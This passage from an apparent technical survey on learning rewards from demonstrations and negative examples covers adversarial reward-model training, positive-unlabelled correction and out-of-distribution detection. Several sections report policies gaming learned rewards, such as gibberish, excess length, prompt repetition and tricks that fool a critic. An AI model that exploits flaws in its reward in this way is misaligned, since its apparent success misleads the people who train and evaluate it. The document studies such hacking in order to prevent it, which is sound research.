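$N$ is the number of recorded preferences, and $N_\epsilon$ measures the variety of reward functions the network can represent. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far a reward that fits the recorded pairs could still underrate $\pi$ relative to the reference policy. The theorem requires $C$ to be finite. So if the data cover a good policy, pessimism won't make the learner choose a much worse one. The constants are large, though. With $R=5$, the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000.

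Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising online posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. A larger model judged how often the smaller model's summaries were better than those written by people. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised this win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain was 9.8 percentage points with 16 samples and 2.6 with 128, with no steady trend in between.

A harder test was to train a policy on each reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF normally adds a penalty on the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, to keep the policy away from answers the reward model may score too highly. The table gives the win rate, with the final divergence in brackets.

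| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on PET's reward did well. PET's best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary RLHF with the penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence of better robustness than of better summaries. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0.

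The theorem covers only best-of-$n$ policies, so it doesn't explain the result obtained without a KL penalty. Best-of-64 sampling can reach a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that supplies the answers, whereas the PPO policy ended at 114 from the reference policy. The starting points differ slightly because the answers were sampled from the reference model at a more random setting, but the policy must still have gone far beyond the answers used as negatives. The lower rewards evidently generalised well here, but a larger model or a longer search could give a different result.

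### Training an adversary to find bad answers

High-scoring answers from a policy are often good, which makes them poor negatives. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to select the bad ones. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores low. The adversary's reward is

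$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-K&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the target model's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $K$ is large enough that answers scoring below $T(x)$ always receive less reward than answers above it. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the adversary receives the most reward for answers that the second model scores very low.

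The adversary found weaknesses in leading reward models of the time. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges rated the higher-scoring answer as worse in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs, depending on the model.

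Bukharin and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which a larger reward model defined true quality. They counted a success when an answer scored above average on the target model but was about two standard deviations below average in true quality. On test prompts, Adv-RM always succeeded. A policy that maximised the target reward, with three times the usual training, succeeded 1.3% of the time, because most of its answers were decent apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

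One method for repairing a reward model pairs each adversarial answer with an above-average ordinary answer and labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences and trains a new model from scratch. A second round attacks the new model and adds more pairs to the same dataset. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the repaired reward kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one, but their best performance was only slightly higher in the controlled test. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers resembled one another and the model overfitted to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

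In the same experiments, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among adversarial answers. Disagreement can therefore identify extreme negatives, even where an uncertainty penalty that subtracts it from every reward would mostly add noise.

Adv-RM misses errors that both reward models share. This would be a serious limitation in offline IRL, because two networks trained on the same demonstrations may extrapolate in the same way. If both learned to reward distance from the start of the corridor, both would assign cell 0 a high reward, and their agreement would give the adversary no incentive to go there.

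*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives further evidence that moderate training on adversarial examples is enough. It combined several kinds of adversarial training at two strengths. A language-model judge preferred policies trained on the resulting rewards, and these policies drifted less from their starting point. The stronger training did not significantly increase the judge's preference further, and its reward model predicted held-out data worse than one with no adversarial training.

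### A language model's own answers

Language models can also learn a reward from demonstrations alone, which is closer to offline IRL. The demonstrations are good answers to a set of prompts, and the model's own answers to the same prompts are the negatives.

A reward model trained this way can learn to detect an answer's source instead of its quality. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that if the demonstrations come from a different model, differences in verbs or formatting may dominate the reward. It proposes fine-tuning the initial model on the demonstrations and using the fine-tuned model's answers as positives, so that the positives and negatives come from closely related models. However, these positives may be worse than the demonstrations they imitate.

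Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, keep the original demonstrations as positives and update the negatives as the policy improves. Their method applies the maximum-likelihood approach of Offline ML-IRL to language models. It alternates between training the policy on the current reward, with a KL penalty, and training the reward on the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big],$$

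where $y$ is the demonstrated answer to prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the policy's own. Comparing two answers to the same prompt means the reward network can't reduce the loss by learning which prompts are easy.

In one experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 demonstration summaries for a 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's win rate against the larger one rose from 24% after ordinary fine-tuning to 33%. The reward model also became more accurate at predicting human preferences it had not seen, so it had learned more than the larger model's style.

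In a second experiment, on general dialogue, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, rose from 55.9% to 69.8%. But its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly below random guessing. The policy's own answers were evidently poor negatives for teaching the reward model about safety.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a reward model that can reason before it scores. In its method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks its answer, and both receive partial rewards for a tie.

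| Task and model size | RARO | Best alternative without a verifier | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, win rate against expert poems, 7 billion | 25.0% | 5.9% | not available |

On the puzzles, the learned critic was nearly as useful as a verifier, a program that checks answers. The gap between them was wider in general mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

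Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead make the reward very simple. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from policy answers using these numbers, their squares and their products.

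The classifier separated the two sources well but was much less useful for choosing among one model's answers. In random pairs of a demonstration and a policy answer, the demonstration scored higher 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for those written for children. But when the classifier picked the best of 16 answers from one model, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative in only 58% of cases, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. The result also fits the warning in *Inverse-RLignment*, because features that distinguish the sources may not help rank answers from the same source.

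Training with PARED as the reward raised a fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%. With a different language model, it raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings gave 75.9%.

### When the negatives keep changing

Sampling negatives from the policy makes the reward and the negatives depend on each other, which can cause an endless cycle in the four-state example. With the squared penalty, each state's reward is the expert's frequency there, half for A and half for B, minus the negatives' frequency. If the first policy stays in C, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.5, −1 and 0. A and B tie, so the next policy might go to A. If the algorithm now uses only that policy's behaviour as negatives, the rewards become −0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The next policy then goes to B, and the one after that returns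 to A. The reward for C has returned to zero because none of the current negatives are in C.

Keeping the negatives from every round prevents this. After 11 rounds, one spent in C and five each in A and B, the rewards are about 0.05 for A and B, −0.09 for C and 0 for D. The policies have matched the expert on average, and C is still penalised. But the differences between rewards shrink as more good behaviour accumulates among the negatives.

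Slower reward updates also help. If each round moves the rewards only a tenth of the way to the new solution, the swings in A and B eventually shrink from 0.5 to about 0.03. But the penalty on C still fades by a tenth per round, so slow updates only delay forgetting. *CLARE* combines both remedies by storing rollouts and updating the reward infrequently.

Cai and colleagues observed such cycles. Without old negatives, RARO's policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, which could no longer detect each trick by the time the policy returned to it. They therefore draw half the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Removing this store reduced the smallest model's accuracy in general mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest loss from removing any single component. Even with the store, rewards oscillated during training on poetry, although performance rose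 overall.

Never updating the negatives causes a different problem. Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED's classifier once, with the fine-tuned model's initial answers as negatives, and then froze it. The classifier had learned to associate length with the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, the policy's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the classifier rated the policy's answers as more expert than the demonstrations, scoring a random demonstration above a random policy answer only 7.6% of the time.

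Refitting the classifier on recent answers kept the length near 648 tokens and brought that figure to 54%, close to an even split. It also raised the win rate against the original model from 58.1% to 85.8%. The refitted classifier gave equal weight to the initial data and to recent answers, so it retained what it had learned about the policy's earlier behaviour. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the win rate was nearly the same with a frozen classifier (83.7%) as with a refitted one (84.6%). Most of the benefit of refitting therefore came from stopping the policy from exploiting length, which someone who inspected the classifier's weights could also have done by hand.

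As the policy improves, its answers come to resemble the expert's, so the average update to the reward approaches zero, leaving mostly sampling noise. In the basic loss without a penalty, the reward then stops changing and keeps what it has learned. A classifier trained from scratch against a perfect policy learns a flat reward, as *CLARE* would without its stored rollouts. A reward from earlier in training may therefore be better for reuse.

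RARO's paired comparisons and ties address the same problem. When the policy is good, a critic given one answer at a time has to guess, and its random guesses become the policy's reward. A critic given an expert answer as well can compare the two for specific differences and return a tie if it finds none. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% without paired comparisons and to 38.6% without ties.

Stable training doesn't guarantee a correct reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a policy and its evaluator can converge on a less visible form of cheating. In PARED, for example, the classifier receives only eight numbers for each answer. If the policy learns to write answers that earn the same helpfulness ratings as the demonstrations but are less helpful, refitting can't correct the error, because the classifier receives the same input for good and bad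 answers.

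## Mislabelled negatives and how hard to push

Every sampler described so far can lower the reward of good behaviour by mistake, because an expert may leave something undone for reasons unrelated to its quality. A driver with two equally quick routes home may usually take one out of habit. If the driver takes the other on 10% of trips, there is a 12% chance that 20 recorded trips won't include it. Similarly, recordings of a surgeon who never cuts an artery by accident won't show how to stop the resulting bleeding.

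More recordings of the same driver will eventually include the second route, but extra recordings of the surgeon may never show the repair that a learner with a less steady hand will need.

### What false negatives cost

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage from mislabelled negatives in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions. Their baseline trains a classifier to separate the agent's episodes from the expert's and uses its output as the reward. As the agent improves, more of its episodes succeed, but the classifier is still trained to score them low. For comparison, they used the environment's true reward to identify successful episodes and remove them from the negatives. The agent never received that reward.

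| Success rate (%), smallest set of demonstrations | All episodes as negatives | Only failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3 | 99.5 |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60.4 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9 | 66.7 |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, the baseline reached 95% to 99%, and filtering added at most 2.5 points. False negatives therefore did the most harm when demonstrations were scarce. The agent trained online, but an offline learner that uses its own model rollouts as negatives has the same problem once its policy becomes good.

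### The positive-unlabelled correction

An offline learner can't filter this way because it has no labels showing which logged episodes succeeded. Positive-unlabelled learning works without those labels by treating the log as a mixture of good and bad behaviour and correcting the loss for the good part.

Let $p$ be the share of the unlabelled data that is good, and assume that this part has the same distribution as the expert data, $\rho^E$. With $\rho^B$ for the bad part, the unlabelled distribution is

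$$\rho^U=p\,\rho^E+(1-p)\,\rho^B.$$

Write $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(r)$ for the classifier's loss on a positive example and $\ell_-=-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ for its loss on a negative one. The ideal loss is $p\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\ell_+]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^B}[\ell_-]$, but nobody has samples from $\rho^B$. Averaging $\ell_-$ over the mixture and rearranging gives the missing term:

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^B}[\ell_-]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^U}[\ell_-]-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\ell_-].$$

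The learner can estimate everything on the right except $p$. Suppose $p=0.3$ and the average negative loss is 0.9 on the unlabelled data and 2.0 on the expert data, where the network's scores are about 0.86. The correction subtracts $0.3\times2.0=0.6$ and leaves 0.3, which is an average loss of $0.3/0.7=0.43$ on the bad data. Ordinary training would also treat the 0.6 as error, although it comes from good behaviour that the network scored correctly.

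The correction also changes the optimal scores. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between states A and B, and the log contains 1,000 visits: 150 to A, 250 to B and 600 to C. Of these, 300 are good and split evenly between A and B, so 100 of the visits to B are bad. Minimising the corrected loss gives $\sigma(r^*)=p\,\rho^E/\rho^U$, capped at 1.

| Training | Score at A | Score at B | Score at C |
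|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Corrected, assuming $p=0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Corrected, with the true $p=0.3$ | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Corrected, assuming $p=0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the right $p$, each score is the probability that a logged visit to that state is good. But the ordinary classifier already ranks the three states correctly. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the correction only rescales the scores. Rescaling can change which route a planner prefers, because a planner adds up rewards, but it can't change how the states rank.

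The correction also fails for good behaviour that the demonstrations lack. If the driver's second route appears in the log but not in the demonstrations, $\rho^E$ is zero on that route, so the corrected score is zero too, whatever $p$ is. Only the network's tendency to score similar inputs alike can raise the route's score.

With limited data, the simple correction can make overfitting worse. Suppose a network memorises the demonstrations, scoring them 0.999 and every unlabelled state 0.1. The estimated loss on bad data is then $0.105-0.3\times6.9=-1.97$, although an average of positive losses can't be negative. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that this estimate can fall far below zero. The usual remedy is to put a floor under the estimate, so that further memorisation can't lower it. To stay above the floor, the network has to give some of the unlabelled data high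 scores too.

### Tests on robots

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied the correction with a floor to the same kind of adversarial training, on a simulated walker and a robot arm. The reward network learned from images, and the policy trained online. All the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting an object, the corrected method came close to the expert and learned faster than the ordinary one. At stacking cubes, it did much better than the ordinary method but fell short of the expert.

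They also tracked the classifier during the lifting task. The ordinary classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected those held out from training. The corrected classifier accepted both sets throughout, and both classifiers rejected a separate set of failures.

Xu and Denil used the same correction to make a reward conservative. They trained a reward model on states with known rewards and a second network to recognise states similar to those. Where the second network's score was 0.5 or lower, they set the reward to zero. In the lifting task, the reward model alone kept giving reward after the arm had dropped the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. The combined reward fell to zero as soon as the gripper left the view, and policies trained on it did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Zero works as a penalty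 here only because the predicted rewards are never negative.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the idea fully offline with a method called ORIL. ORIL trains a reward network to separate demonstrations from logged episodes, labels all the data with the learned reward, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled data. The reward network trains on only half the log, which limits memorisation. Each robot-arm task had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations.

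| Average return | Sliding | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |
| ORIL with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| ORIL without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the log | 58 | 208 |
| Behavioural cloning of the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |

The correction helped on three of the four robot-arm tasks. On sliding, replacing fixed labels with any learned reward network improved results more than adding the correction to ordinary training did. ORIL's policy step also limits the damage from a bad reward, because it imitates logged actions that its value estimates favour. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the reward would still work for a policy that searches beyond the log.

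### Why $p$ is hard to estimate

In the example above, assuming $p=0.1$ puts every score below one half, and assuming $p=0.5$ makes B look as good as A. The floor adds a further problem when $p$ is too high. Once A's score is high enough, the estimated loss on bad data stays below the floor whatever score the network gives C, so nothing keeps C's score low. Xu and Denil found both effects in the lifting task, where the classifier treated everything as failure when $p$ was low and as success when $p$ was high. A value of 0.5 gave the best policy, but they warn that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. They also kept $p$ fixed, although in online training the true share rises as the policy improves.

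The data alone give only an upper limit on $p$. In the example, $p$ can't exceed $0.15/0.5=0.3$, because a larger share would imply more good visits to A than the log contains. The limit equals the true share here only because no bad behaviour reaches A. In a continuous space, computing even this limit requires the learner to estimate a ratio of two densities from a few demonstrations.

In practice, people guess $p$. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every task. They report that about 25% of the robot-arm episodes succeeded, although the number of demonstrations they drew implies between 30% and 60%, depending on the task. They also doubled the size of four other datasets by adding low-quality episodes, which lowered the true share of good episodes, but kept $p$ the same. ORIL's score barely changed on one task and rose by 10% on another, but it fell by 13% and 27% on the other two.

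Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, found a similar tolerance. Their method, TAILO, first trains a corrected classifier with $p=0.2$, then trains a second classifier using the 80% of logged trajectories with the lowest average scores as "safe" negatives. In one set of experiments, where expert behaviour made up less than 4% of the log, changing $p$ made little difference. Using only 30% of the trajectories as negatives, however, reduced performance. When they swapped components between TAILO and ORIL, the method of obtaining the policy mattered most and the form of the correction least, but removing positive-unlabelled learning greatly reduced performance in some settings.

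This tolerance is less surprising because $p$ doesn't affect the ideal ranking of states. TAILO also needs only a rough ranking, since it uses its scores just to decide which logged actions to copy. A planner that weighs rewards against one another along a route depends more on their exact size.

### Negatives that are certainly bad

The opposite strategy avoids doubtful negatives altogether, for example by collecting behaviour that people have labelled as bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines expert demonstrations with undesirable ones, and *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from trajectories known to be unwanted plus an unlabelled log. One of the comparison methods in *SafeMIL* reverses the correction, so that the bad data are labelled and the good behaviour has to be found in the unlabelled mixture.

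Another way is to construct bad examples. In the BabyAI experiments, Żołna and colleagues paired the agent's episodes with randomly chosen wrong instructions. An episode that reaches the yellow key almost certainly fails to reach the red ball. They added a second classifier whose negatives were demonstrations cut off before the end. With the smallest demonstration sets, this raised success to between 96.5% and 98.9% on the three tasks, without access to the true reward.

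A version that paired the expert's own episodes with wrong instructions needed no agent behaviour, so its reward could be trained offline. But with the largest demonstration set, the agent succeeded at putting one object next to another only 53.1% of the time, apparently because it exploited a classifier that had never trained on behaviour like its own. Adding the cut-off demonstrations raised this to 99.6%. Even negatives whose labels are certain may not cover the mistakes a policy will make.

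### Penalising actions that nobody can take

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* uses negatives that can't be good because no agent can carry them out. Its method, PARS, learns Q-values from logged rewards. It distinguishes unseen actions inside the convex hull of the logged actions at a state, which is the set of all their weighted averages, from those outside it. If the logged actions are −0.5 and 0.3 and the permitted range is −1 to 1, then 0 lies inside the hull and 0.8 lies outside. The network interpolates between known values inside the hull, but outside it tends to continue the trend at the edge, even if that trend is upward.

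PARS pulls the values of actions far beyond the permitted range towards the lowest possible return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim \text{infeasible}}\big[(Q(s,a)-Q_{\min})^2\big],\qquad Q_{\min}=\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $y$ is the usual Bellman target and $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward, after any rescaling. With permitted actions between −1 and 1, the infeasible ones come from 100 to 200, or from 1,000 to 2,000, and from the corresponding negative ranges. The wide gap limits how much the negatives lower Q for permitted actions. If Q falls in a straight line from 10 at action 0.3 to 0 at action 100, it has lost only 0.07 by action 1, which is enough to remove the upward trend. Sampling the negatives closer to the permitted range gave worse policies. But the loss doesn't force Q to fall in a straight line, so Q could still rise just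 outside the data before it falls.

PARS also multiplies the rewards by a large constant and normalises the activations within each layer of the network. Together, these changes make the network treat actions outside the data as less similar to logged ones.

| Average score on D4RL | PARS | Best of ten earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 81.6 | 60.6 |
| Hand manipulation | 79.9 | 75.0 |
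| Locomotion | 77.3 | 76.3 |

PARS's lead is large only in the mazes, and the infeasible actions explain only part of it. On their own, these actions improved performance, but the benefit shrank as the reward scale grew. Combining them with scaling and normalisation worked best. Adding them to implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates unlogged actions, made almost no difference. PARS also relies on 4 to 10 Q-networks, partly to correct errors inside the hull, where its negatives do not directly help.

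The equivalent for a reward network that takes actions as input is to pair logged states with impossible actions and train their reward towards a low target. The target would be set by convention, such as −1 when the target for expert data is 1. These negatives can't be mislabelled, and they would make the network less likely to reward increasingly violent movements.

They would not correct rewards for unseen states. For that, the sampler needs impossible states, such as position −100 in the corridor. If the reward falls in a straight line from 0 at cell 3 to −1 at position −100, cell 0 gets about −0.03 instead of its mistaken 2. The straight line is again an assumption, and in most state spaces impossible states are harder to choose. Images, for example, have no obvious counterpart to a position 100 times too far away. Many bad states also lie between good ones, such as a hole that the expert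 walked around in the middle of a floor. PARS always had true rewards in its data, so its results don't test any of these extensions.

### Too little and too much

Even when the negatives are well chosen, we still have to decide how much weight to give them. In the corridor, both kinds of error have thresholds. Lowering the mistaken reward in cell 0 from 2 to 1.1 doesn't change the policy, because the reward has to drop below 1 before an agent starting in cell 3 walks right.

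Pushing too hard does harm when a negative is false. Suppose cell 4 is a false negative and its reward falls to $-m$. Walking right then earns $7.29-0.9m$, while moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 earns nothing. When $m$ exceeds 8.1, the agent stops trying to reach cell 6 and never finishes the task. If the push is too weak, the policy can instead go somewhere the expert never went.

If held-out demonstrations score much lower than the ones used in training, as they did for Xu and Denil's ordinary classifier, the push is too strong or the network has memorised its positives. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal a push that is too weak, because the remaining overestimates lie where there are no data. A few recorded failures would help reveal these overestimates, but only for similar failures.

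Running the policy helps only if someone can judge the result. On a benchmark, researchers can compare settings by the true reward, as Yue and colleagues did to select *CLARE*'s threshold $u$. The PARS evaluation allowed about ten combinations of settings, including the penalty weight $\alpha$. Conservative objective models avoid choosing the weight directly, but they depend on measured scores. Someone who has only demonstrations must either guess the weight or ask people to rate the behaviour.

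### When conservative training is followed by online training

*Pessimism's Paradox* argues that erring on the side of caution is not the safest response to this uncertainty for language models. The experiment first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The versions used $\beta=0.310$, 1.000 and 2.379, where $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its original behaviour. Each version then trained online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three learned reward models as its reward.

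The measure of reward hacking compares how much the learned reward and accuracy have each grown relative to their starting values. It sums the difference over training, counting only the periods when the learned reward has grown more. The total rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of appearing in increasing order. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy during online training also grew with $\beta$, so the versions differed in both phases. And for most of training the difference was negative, meaning accuracy had grown more than the learned reward.

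In the least conservative version, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The most likely explanation is that the measured starting accuracy was zero, so the formula divided by a tiny constant and a few correct answers produced an enormous negative number. Negative values add nothing to the total, so this version may have scored well partly because of how the measure works.

The proposed mechanism also has little support. Conservative training is supposed to narrow the range of answers, leaving the model fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward. But the three versions had nearly identical entropy, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in the appendix implies that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of what the main text proposes. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the answers were closer to the reward models' training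 data.

The experiment also tested a different kind of conservatism. It varied how closely a policy stayed to its starting point, then optimised every version against an ordinary reward. Conservative reward learning changes the reward itself, so the result doesn't show that lowering rewards on negatives leads to more hacking. PET, by contrast, did make the reward model pessimistic, and it made later policy training more robust.

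The result would matter more for a learner that draws its negatives from a cautious policy. If caution narrowed the policy's behaviour, the negatives would also come from a narrow region, and the reward's errors elsewhere would remain until a less cautious policy reached them.

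## What coverage sampled negatives can guarantee

Training directly lowers the reward only at the negatives it samples. Any guarantee about the rest of the space requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the reward can change between samples or on how much a later policy differs from the sampler.

### A low average

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the negatives have an average reward of −0.8. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all nonnegative, with an average of 0.2. By Markov's inequality, at most a fifth of the negatives can have an original reward of zero or more, and at most a tenth can have an original reward of 1. Each limit can be reached. For example, if a tenth of the negatives have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of −1, the average is −0.8.

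An optimised policy seeks out that tenth. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a lemma that converts an average under one distribution into a bound under another. If a policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the sampler did, its average of any nonnegative quantity is at most $C$ times the sampler's. In this example,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\le -1+0.2\,C.$$

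With $C=5$ the bound is 0, so the policy's average reward need not be negative. With $C=10$ the bound is 1, which every policy satisfies. If the policy visits a pair that the sampler never produces, $C$ is infinite.

Optimisation makes large ratios likely. In the earlier softmax example, a mistaken bonus of $5\lambda$ raised the share of over-scored trajectories from 1% to 60%, so $C$ is about 60. To keep such a policy's average reward below −0.5, the negatives would need an average reward below −0.99.

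The average is only an estimate, and computing it on the negatives used in training makes the reward look more conservative than it is. If 1,000 fresh negatives all score below zero, one can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the sampler's output scores zero or more, but a policy's behavior could still fall entirely within that 0.3%.

Researchers have measured this gap in image classification, where networks also have to give low scores to inputs unlike their training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors against a large auxiliary set of outliers, which significantly improved the detection of anomalies that the set did not contain (*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*). In a classifier, outlier exposure lowers the confidence (the probability of the most likely label) on outliers, much as negatives lower a reward.

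Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The test outliers were photographs of house numbers. A random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random house-number photograph 97.6% of the time. Bitterwolf and colleagues then searched for changes to each house-number photograph that would raise the classifier's confidence, altering no pixel by more than 1% of its range. With these changes, the figure fell to 3.7%. The classifier gave outliers low confidence on average, but almost every outlier was close to an image that received high confidence.

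### Filling the space

A limit on how quickly the reward changes would rule out such points. A reward has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving a distance $d$ changes it by at most $Ld$. If a negative has reward $-m$, the reward is then at most zero everywhere within a distance $m/L$ of it.

If we measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, each negative protects a cube, with sides of 0.5 when $m=1$ and $L=4$. Observations in HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, have 17 dimensions. If each dimension is scaled to run from 0 to 1, filling the resulting box takes $2^{17}=131{,}072$ cubes with a negative at the centre of each, which a computer can handle.

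But with $L=20$ the cubes have sides of 0.1, and filling the box takes $10^{17}$ of them. Placing one negative in each cube would take about 3,000 years at a million negatives per second. A million negatives in total would protect at most one part in 100 billion of the box. If the reward also depends on HalfCheetah's six action variables, the number of cubes rises to $10^{23}$.

A small $L$ reduces the count but also limits how quickly the reward can change between states. If expert states have a reward of 1 and negatives a reward of −1, the two must be at least $2/L$ apart. With $L=4$, they must differ by at least half the width of the box in at least one coordinate. A driving reward would have to change faster than that, because a car that is safe beside the kerb may be only a few centimetres from the pavement.

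Ordinary training doesn't enforce any particular $L$, nor does it automatically make networks less confident far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always make confident predictions there. Sampling therefore cannot guarantee a low reward throughout a 17-dimensional space unless the reward is too smooth to be very useful.

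The count would be far smaller if the robot could reach only a low-dimensional set of states, because unreachable states would need no negatives. Covering a three-dimensional set of similar extent takes about 1,000 cubes with sides of 0.1, and covering a five-dimensional set takes about 100,000. However, the sampler would have to stay on the reachable set, which requires either an accurate dynamics model or a description of that set. The dimension is also easy to underestimate. A robot with a perfectly steady gait repeats a one-dimensional loop of states, but the negatives have to cover every gait and every fall that an optimiser might find.

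### Limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when a learner can recognise unfamiliar states without filling the space with negatives. The learner trains only on normal data and must then tell normal inputs from outliers. The paper calls this problem learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its class of classifiers can achieve as the data grow, whatever the normal and outlier distributions are, within a stated family.

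If the family includes every pair of distributions, the problem is not learnable, because normal data and outliers can overlap. Overlap is common in reward learning. For example, good and bad drivers both wait at red lights. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the problem is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. It shows that learning can fail even when normal inputs and outliers do not overlap, any classifier is allowed, and the amount of data needed can depend on the distribution. This disproves a conjecture about when detection should be possible from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. A finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and infinitely many normal distributions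 are consistent with it. A learner may accept outliers if it treats the gaps as normal, or reject most normal inputs if it does not.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that the problem is solvable if every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal input. The learner can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer normal inputs as the data grow. If the normal inputs also lie in a region of known size, the same number of examples is enough for a given accuracy, whatever the distribution. Limiting how sharply the probability density of either kind of input can change has a similar effect.

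A reward could follow the same rule by staying low everywhere except near demonstrations. This reverses the Lipschitz argument, because the demonstrations now have to cover the expert's region, which is much smaller than the whole space. But the condition fails wherever good and bad states are close together, as at the kerb.

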